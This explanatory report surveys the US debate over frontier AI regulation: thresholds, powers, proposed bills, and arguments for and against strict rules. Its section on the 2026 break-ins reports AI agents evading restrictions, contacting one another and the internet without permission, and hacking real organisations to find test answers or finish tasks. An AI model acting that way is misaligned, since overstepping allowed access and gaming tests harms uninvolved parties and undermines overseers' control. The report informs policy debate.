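# How much regulation frontier AI needs: the US debate and its main proposals

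## What is frontier AI, and who can make rules for it in the United States?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate, analyse data and operate other software without separate training for each job. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The United States has no federal statute on the safety of these systems, and since 2023 politicians, companies and researchers have argued over whether it needs one. Some want the government to license or stop the most advanced work. Others think existing law is enough, or that companies can police themselves.

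Two years ago, AI was best known for simple tasks such as looking up information and generating images, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and a few Chinese companies are some way behind. The barrier to entry is largely the cost of computing, which lawmakers have also used to decide which companies their rules should cover.

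### How the law picks out a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process text and other data. This process is called training, and engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 is the first state law on frontier safety. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, uses the same threshold.

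Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, sustains roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the computation would cost around $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments, so a university laboratory or small start-up will not cross that threshold by accident.

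Counting the operations used to train a model is a reasonably practical legal test, even though the worry is about what the model can do. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, considering whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power does reasonably well on all three criteria, because a company plans its chip budget before training begins, the test is a single number, and outsiders can make estimates from chip purchases and electricity use. A test of dangerous abilities fails the first criterion, since nobody can run it on a model that does not yet exist.

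Still, the computing threshold is only a proxy for a model's abilities. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the line. California's legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The federal bill is less flexible on this point. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a new Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it, which a regulator would need if dangerous models came to require less computing to train.

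Lawmakers also set financial thresholds so that the heaviest duties fall on the richest companies. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and amendments gave developers below that line a lighter transparency reporting duty, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The federal FRONTIER Act also counts spending. Its "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, and its "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in such spending. A laboratory that spends billions but has little revenue could therefore fall below California's threshold and still qualify for the federal "large" tier.

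### Catastrophic risk and other harms

The frontier bills deal with one class of danger, which they call catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
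- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act's version is similar but also covers help with cyber weapons. Both versions exclude information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

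The definition covers only harm from a "single incident," so it excludes ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $1 billion. It also excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm, even if the family has a strong lawsuit.

Other laws cover harms of that kind. Civil rights law applies to a hiring program that rejects applicants by race. A scam call in a cloned voice is fraud, and federal rules on children's online privacy apply to chatbot companies as they do to other website operators. Legislators are also writing rules for particular uses of AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists state measures on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. In Congress, the Senate voted in January 2026 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue whoever makes or spreads them, while a bill against deceptive AI media in federal elections had only been introduced, according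 to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). People can support all of these measures without supporting frontier regulation, and can support frontier regulation without supporting these measures.

### Who can act

Congress has the widest powers. It can use its constitutional authority over interstate commerce to impose duties on every frontier developer in the country, attach fines or prison terms, set up and fund a regulator, and displace state law. But getting enough agreement to pass a bill is difficult. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and, in practice, 60 of 100 senators to end debate. It then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bipartisan safety bills were in circulation in September 2026, but none had a critical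 mass of support. The same week, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals with no timetable for a vote: Kennedy's kill switch bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

A president can act much faster, but an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and binds private companies only where a statute already allows it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. That order brought the 10^26 figure into American policy. A later president can easily revoke such an order, as President Trump did with this one on his first day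 back in office in January 2025.

Presidents can also influence companies without issuing an executive order, because the government is a large customer and companies want its goodwill. In early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes Congress, an agency using power that Congress gave it, or a court.

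Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives customers about the safety of its product. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of advanced chips. No statute gives any agency a general power to license frontier models before release. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so it is risky for an agency to use an old statute to regulate a new technology.

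People disagree about how far the government's existing powers reach, and those who think they reach far include people on both the right and the left. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, Roll Call reported. From the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) also argued for using existing laws.

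The agency most directly concerned with frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, and was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. CAISI tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, but it cannot demand access to a model or keep one off the market. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the chip costs for one training run at the legal threshold. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center permanently in law, with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed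 $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need.

States can regulate frontier AI without a specific grant of power from Congress because they have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety. A state as large as California can in effect set terms for the whole industry, since no major developer wants to give up its market. California, New York and Illinois have all used this authority to regulate frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable duties while the federal government did nothing. States have been cautious, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington, D.C., think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those that became law largely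 mirrored what the industry was already doing. States also have no control over exports or national defence, and the Constitution limits how far they can burden interstate commerce.

Courts act after something has gone wrong. Existing injury law lets people sue for damages when a product or a careless company harms them, and existing consumer law lets individuals and state attorneys general sue over deceptive or unfair conduct. But a court hears one case at a time, often years after the event, and the plaintiff must prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm. Judges can also strike down what the other branches do, so any ambitious rule from an agency or a state is likely to face a lawsuit.

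### When federal and state law collide

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal floor sets a national minimum but lets states be stricter, while a federal ceiling bars states from going beyond the national standard.

Proposals differ widely in how much state law they would displace and what they would put in its place. A proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have removed all of them except laws of general application and substituted what the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called "essentially nothing". A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 paired a three-year preemption with new federal programmes (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Trahan's later position is less clear. Her office's undated summary of the FRONTIER Act includes a clause that stops states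 from placing new duties on developers in the areas the act covers, such as audits and incident reports. But Hashim and colleagues, writing about the revised bill on December 4, report that it does not preempt stronger state laws.

### From the Biden order to December 2026

Biden signed the first major federal measure on frontier AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state laws from a budget bill. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and in December New York passed its own law and Trump signed an order against state AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Within a few weeks around the start of June, Illinois legislators passed a frontier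 safety bill, the White House issued an order on AI security, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. As of early December 2026 Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills under discussion, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treats a federal standard as possible in the new Congress.

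### A ladder of strictness

The proposals differ mainly in how much they let government do, and how early. From mildest to strictest, the options are:

1. Existing law only. Prosecutors, agencies and courts use the powers they have, and Congress adds nothing.
2. Voluntary promises. Companies publish safety policies or accept government tests, and no law compels them to keep their word. House Speaker Mike Johnson took this view in September 2026 when he said that AI companies "can self-police".
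3. Transparency rules. Developers must publish safety plans, test results or incident reports. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, but it sets no level of safety that the plans must reach.
4. Audits. Outsiders check the developer's work. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers, and would make the very largest hire an assessor that holds a government licence.
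5. Blocking powers. Companies may release models by default, and government may stop a dangerous one. Under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
6. Prior approval. Here the default is reversed, and a developer must wait for permission. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before release.
7. Limits on development. The law forbids or restricts some kinds of AI research outright, as Sanders's proposed ban would.

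A single bill can combine several of these options, as the FRONTIER Act does. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can accompany any of them or replace the stricter ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that combined a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, with a power to block unsafe models.

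## What is the case for much stricter rules?

People who want much stricter rules are asking for the upper steps of the ladder, from blocking powers to limits on development. Some of them work in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that publishing safety plans was the right requirement while the dangers were vague, and that government should now be able to stop or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Supporters differ on the remedy, but most versions of their argument rest on five premises:

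1. Developers would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe they caused.
2. Competition punishes a company that is more careful than its rivals.
3. Outsiders cannot see what the companies know about their models.
4. Nobody can undo some of the possible harms.
5. AI capability grows faster than legislatures make law.

If developers suffer little of the harm their systems cause, have reason to hurry and keep what they know private, their own judgement is a poor guide to how much safety the public needs. If the harm is permanent, waiting for the first disaster and then compensating the victims won't work. If Congress is slow, regulators must have their powers before they need them. These premises support binding rules in general but not a particular kind, so someone could accept them all and still prefer audits to licensing.

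### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $70 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $100 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $100 million ($100 billion × 1/1,000), so society as a whole gains $30 million on average if the developer buys the safeguard.

The developer's own calculation depends on how much of the $100 billion it would have to pay.

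| Share of the harm the developer would bear | Expected saving to the developer | Result after paying $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | gain of $30 million |
| 70% | $70 million | break even |
| 10% | $10 million | loss of $60 million |

A company that expects to bear a tenth of the damage will reject the safeguard even if its managers agree with every number in the example. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and factory pollution is the textbook case. The developer's share would probably be small in a real catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them. Lost customers and a damaged reputation would increase that share, though probably not to 70% of $100 billion.

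This safeguard is worth its $70 million cost only if it removes a risk greater than about 1 in 1,400. At 1 in 2,000, society would do better to spend the money elsewhere. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. So the arithmetic gives a good reason to distrust the companies' incentives, but a regulator can't use it to decide which safeguards to require.

### Why a careful company loses ground

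Safety work also takes time, and the delay may cost a company more than the work itself. If two rival developers both hold back a new model for three months of extra testing, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, its rival sells the better product for those three months, and the company that waited may lose investors and staff as well as revenue. Each has a reason to release at once, even if both would prefer that both waited. A rule that binds them equally removes the disadvantage of waiting, so a company can sincerely ask for such a law while declining to act alone.

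The companies' statements provide some evidence of this pressure. OpenAI (2026) said the controls it introduced after a security incident in July came "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic supports slowing frontier AI development only through a coordinated and verifiable approach, which its competitors would also have to follow.

But OpenAI did lock away the model most responsible for the incident and delay some of its largest training runs, without any statute requiring it. Competition evidently discourages caution without making it impossible. However, OpenAI slowed down after a public embarrassment, and the premise is about what companies do beforehand. American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, so it could remove only the domestic part of the race.

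### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered the computer systems of uninvolved organisations. In each case, the companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. Testers ask the model to break into a system inside a closed practice environment. To see its full ability, they switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

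The OpenAI incident was the most serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents (copies of a model that work on their own) began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet during training, both without the company's permission. In July, agents stuck on a very hard hacking test worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

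OpenAI first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also found that its training might have encouraged the behaviour, because some agents had earned rewards after getting around restrictions.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. The model then entered the systems of a security company that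 had installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization and stopped once it realized that the target was real. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed.

At first Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational mistake than to a fault in the models. In September it called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. The models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop looks partly like luck, because it kept going in most replays. Anthropic found no sign that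 any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

Models from Meta and Google were involved in similar incidents. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's service and, according to press reports relayed by Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), altered that company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. A Google security executive said the model had misidentified the sites as part of its test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

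One contractor, the security company Irregular, ran the Meta and Google tests and built the environments in Anthropic's four cases. All those models got online through the same kind of mistake, repeated across customers, so these cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. That mistake does not explain how the OpenAI agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be closed. It also does not explain a case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorized actions.

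The break-ins are also a small example of an externality. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the owners of the 15 systems had no part in Anthropic's, yet both had to deal with the intrusions. The developer may still face some of the consequences. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### What outsiders could not see

The best support for the information premise is how these incidents came to light. Google's happened in May, and a newspaper made it public in September. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet for months. Anthropic managed to contact two of its first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen the agents' message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity,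 and the on-call staff let the test continue. No regulator, customer or neighbouring company could have known any of this.

Outside investigators saw only what the companies chose to show them. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to study only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the first message board in May and June and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers still have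 to rely on the company for the underlying facts.

Access has improved since. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. Companies have also disclosed a good deal that the law did not require. Supporters of stricter rules reply that a company can withdraw anything it grants voluntarily.

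A legal duty to report helps only if it is well drafted. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would make developers report certain grave events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Every break-in described above took place during a structured test. The draft predates the news from Hugging Face, though its sponsors cited the incident when they introduced the bill. Another House member, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wants to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

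Laws that require disclosure can't solve a second information problem, which is that the companies themselves often don't know how their models behave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first trouble to discover that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Finding such problems takes research, and probably inspectors with the skill to do some of it.

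### Harms that cannot be undone

Companies usually learn safety by making mistakes and fixing them. If a software update makes a chatbot rude, engineers can restore the old version the same afternoon. This works less well when the mistake is permanent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall every copy, just as nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. In such cases a delay keeps options open, which is valuable even to people who think a disaster is unlikely.

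Misuse of AI for hacking is already well documented. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, against roughly 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, human operators stepped in at a few decision points, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. In 2026 Google disrupted hackers who had used AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). Amodei treats Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as proof that frontier models can threaten banks and critical infrastructure. However, victims can reverse most damage from hacking by replacing passwords and restoring backups, though at considerable expense.

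Biological weapons fit the premise far better, but the evidence on them is thinner. The second International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts released in February 2026, noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025, when they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Direct tests have been less alarming. In a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to producing a virus. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model of December 2026. Amodei himself writes only that biological risks "may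 soon follow" the cyber ones.

### Capability and the speed of law

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

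In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The following winter Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses with one of the paper's co-authors. In November 2026 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held through a two-year Congress, horizons would double between six and seven times, growing about a hundredfold.

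A hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundredfold more danger. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes reading a test of software engineering as a forecast for office work in general. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how much better a model with twice the horizon is. But the premise requires only that models gain important new abilities while a bill is still in committee, and the hacking results of 2026 show that they do.

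The speed of AI development also complicates the case for stricter rules. Amodei concedes that a detailed safety law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers and burdened companies with pointless paperwork. A law that fixes technical requirements today could become outdated just as badly. Supporters therefore tend to want Congress to establish the legal authority and let an agency or licensed experts set the standards, which means trusting them with a lot of discretion.

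### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

The United States already requires permission for some dangerous products. Amodei thinks AI is currently most comparable to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes an approach modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If models later threaten humanity as a whole, he expects that nuclear materials will become the better comparison and that tougher rules will be needed.

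| Industry | What government controls before the public is exposed | What makes the control workable |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The FAA authorizes test flights and certifies each airliner design | Engineers can estimate failure rates; a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours |
| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial before the first patient takes the drug, and must approve the drug before sale | Randomized trials measure what a fixed substance does to patients |
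| Nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses construction and operation, and keeps resident inspectors at working plants | Reactors are few, large and impossible to hide |

The comparison shows that private companies can operate under strict approval rules in industries that the public values. Flying became extremely safe under such a system. But approval doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

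It also shows that control in these industries starts well before the product goes on sale. The 2026 break-ins all happened during tests, several of them with models that the public could not yet use. An AI law that required approval only at release would have come too late for the break-ins involving those models. Rules for test flights are a closer comparison, and the AI equivalent would be standards for how companies contain and monitor models that are still under development.

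The analogy is weakest on measurement. An aircraft certifier knows how metal fatigues and can calculate how often a part will fail. No comparable method exists for AI models. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real, so it had not tested for the behaviour that later appeared. It now has such a test, and expects other gaps remain. A regulator that had to certify Mythos 5 would presumably have run similar checks and passed it.

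The pace of AI development is another difficulty. By Amodei's figures, a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year. Many rules for the older industries also came in response to deaths. Congress required proof of drug safety in 1938, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people, and created the FAA in 1958, after a series of mid-air collisions. Supporters of strict AI rules want them in place before people die, so they have no accident record on which to base a standard.

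### Limited damage and disputed risk

Critics of the alarm over the break-ins fairly point out that nobody died and that the damage came nowhere near the billion dollars that the frontier bills treat as catastrophic. Gemini reportedly took no data from the systems it entered, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the episode to human error. Irregular said that the Meta case involved no "sophisticated cyber action", according to *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Ross McKerchar, a security specialist at the firm Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases are mainly about containment, and that the security basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

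Supporters of stricter rules usually reply that these incidents were near misses. The damage was small largely because the models were only trying to finish a test. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face and did little with it beyond searching for answers. Someone with worse intentions could use the same abilities to attack a hospital. Newer models still take harmful actions, though less often. In Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors did so in roughly 30%.

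McKerchar's diagnosis still seems right for most of the cases, and it counts against leaving things as they are. If ordinary isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-ins, then some of the richest companies in the world had neglected basic precautions, and a rule requiring them would cost little. The incidents do not show that government should approve every release, since better containment would have dealt with most of them.

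The dispute over catastrophic risk is harder to settle. Bengio and the other experts wrote in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, and that specialists disagreed widely about whether later systems would acquire them. The summer's events do not refute this, because OpenAI was able to shut down its agents once it understood what was happening, even though they had evaded their restrictions for weeks. The same experts also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

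The risk isn't zero just because people disagree about its size, and the earlier arithmetic offers a way to choose safeguards even though nobody knows the true figure. The $70 million safeguard was worth buying only if the risk was above about 1 in 1,400, but a $1 million safeguard would pay for itself at a risk of 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can therefore support incident reports and properly sealed test environments. A licensing system that delayed every frontier model by a year would cost many billions of dollars, so its supporters would have to believe that the risk is high and that the licensing body could actually reduce it.

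## What is the case for few or no new rules?

Opponents of new frontier rules argue that the proposed rules would do more harm than good or would address the wrong problem. Few say that AI is harmless. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to remove federal rules that slow AI companies down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, support transparency and audits but don't want the government to decide which models people may use. The opponents' arguments are largely independent, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

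### Fixed costs and small developers

Complying with a law costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, because its lawyers must read the same statute and its staff write the same reports. Suppose complying with a frontier AI law takes 20 specialists, each paid $400,000 a year, for a total of $8 million a year. That is 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 1.6% for one that takes in $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $5 million could not pay it.

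A rule meant to restrain the largest companies can therefore shield them from competition, and some critics suspect that this is why large laboratories ask for regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a Senate hearing that differing state laws give "more power" to big companies that can afford to comply, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

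Developers of open-weight models also worry that a law could in effect ban open release by requiring them to monitor how people use a model or to switch it off later. They can do neither after publishing the weights for anyone to download. Such a law would also take free models away from the small companies and universities that build on them.

Size thresholds address most of the complaint about the burden on small firms. For a developer above SB 53's revenue threshold, the hypothetical $8 million would be a minor expense. Thresholds help less with open models, because a start-up may depend on weights published by a company above the threshold. For open-weight developers, the kind of rule matters more than the size of the company, because they can publish a safety plan as easily as anyone else but cannot recall a model once they have released its weights.

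### What European privacy law did

The best-studied case of regulation hurting technology companies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, the paper estimated that GDPR reduced long-run app use and consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, by about a third each. But the surviving apps became less intrusive, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes.

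The study's lack of a control group, meaning comparable apps that the law did not affect, is a serious weakness. Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out in *Response* that without one, the effect of GDPR can't be separated from that of other changes in the Play Store in 2018. They think the study probably overestimates the exits.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made a better comparison, using investment in European and American start-ups before and after the law took effect. They found that European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to American ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites use for purposes such as advertising and measurement. In the first week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15% for European visitors, and the market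 became more concentrated because websites tended to keep Google. This is good evidence that a privacy law can help a dominant company.

Much of this does not carry over to frontier AI. GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled Europeans' data, including a hobbyist with one free app. If an app earns nothing, an afternoon of paperwork is reason enough to delete it. A company that has spent $140 million on computing for a single model will not abandon it to avoid writing a safety report, so the exit figures are almost no guide to what Google or Anthropic would do. The findings on new entry and investment are more relevant, since investors in a start-up that hopes to build frontier models will consider the cost of complying with the rules. The GDPR studies also leave out what may be the greatest harm from a strict AI law. If government held back a frontier model, it would also hold back every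 company building products on that model, and most of those companies are small.

Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, reports one survey that deals with AI directly. In it, 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, against 44% of American developers. A trade association commissioned the survey, which relied on the companies' own judgments about delays. Even if the figures are accurate, the gap is only 15 percentage points.

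Frontier safety laws are too new for a study of this kind, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. But if the laws that passed mostly require what the large developers were already doing, as the CSIS comparison of state bills suggests, the extra cost to those developers is probably small. This reasoning would not apply to licensing, which nobody in the American industry has yet had to go through.

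### Rules written too early

Regulators who act before they understand a technology may set the wrong standard, and a bad standard can stay in force for decades because repealing it takes almost as much effort as passing it. Kraus gives several examples of old rules that unintentionally obstruct AI. Transport regulations are often written for human drivers or pilots. Lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, which is difficult if the decision came from a model that nobody fully understands.

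Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former senator from Texas, drew the opposite lesson from the early internet in a 2024 op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". They argued that President Clinton let private companies lead and that this "hands-off approach" produced extraordinary growth. Kraus grants that the argument carries weight but thinks it oversimplifies the history. Under Clinton, the government also sued Microsoft for abusing its dominance, and Congress passed a children's privacy law. Most of the EU's major technology rules came when the American giants were already dominant, so those rules can't be the main reason that Europe has so few giants of its own.

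Legislators can reduce the danger of locking in a mistake by giving a law an expiry date or requiring regular reviews, as SB 53 does for its definitions. They can also let developers write their own safety plans, so the statute contains no technical standard to go out of date. The danger of lock-in is a strong argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but a weak one against a duty to report that a model has broken into someone's server. Incident reports are also one of the few ways a government can learn which standards it should eventually write.

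### Laws that already apply

Cruz also argues that most of the necessary law already exists. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* quotes him with approval: "We have tools in place to go after misuse." Fraud, for example, is illegal with or without a chatbot. On this view, Congress should look for specific gaps and fill them with narrow laws. Cruz co-sponsored one such law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers publishing intimate images online, real or computer-generated, without the subject's consent.

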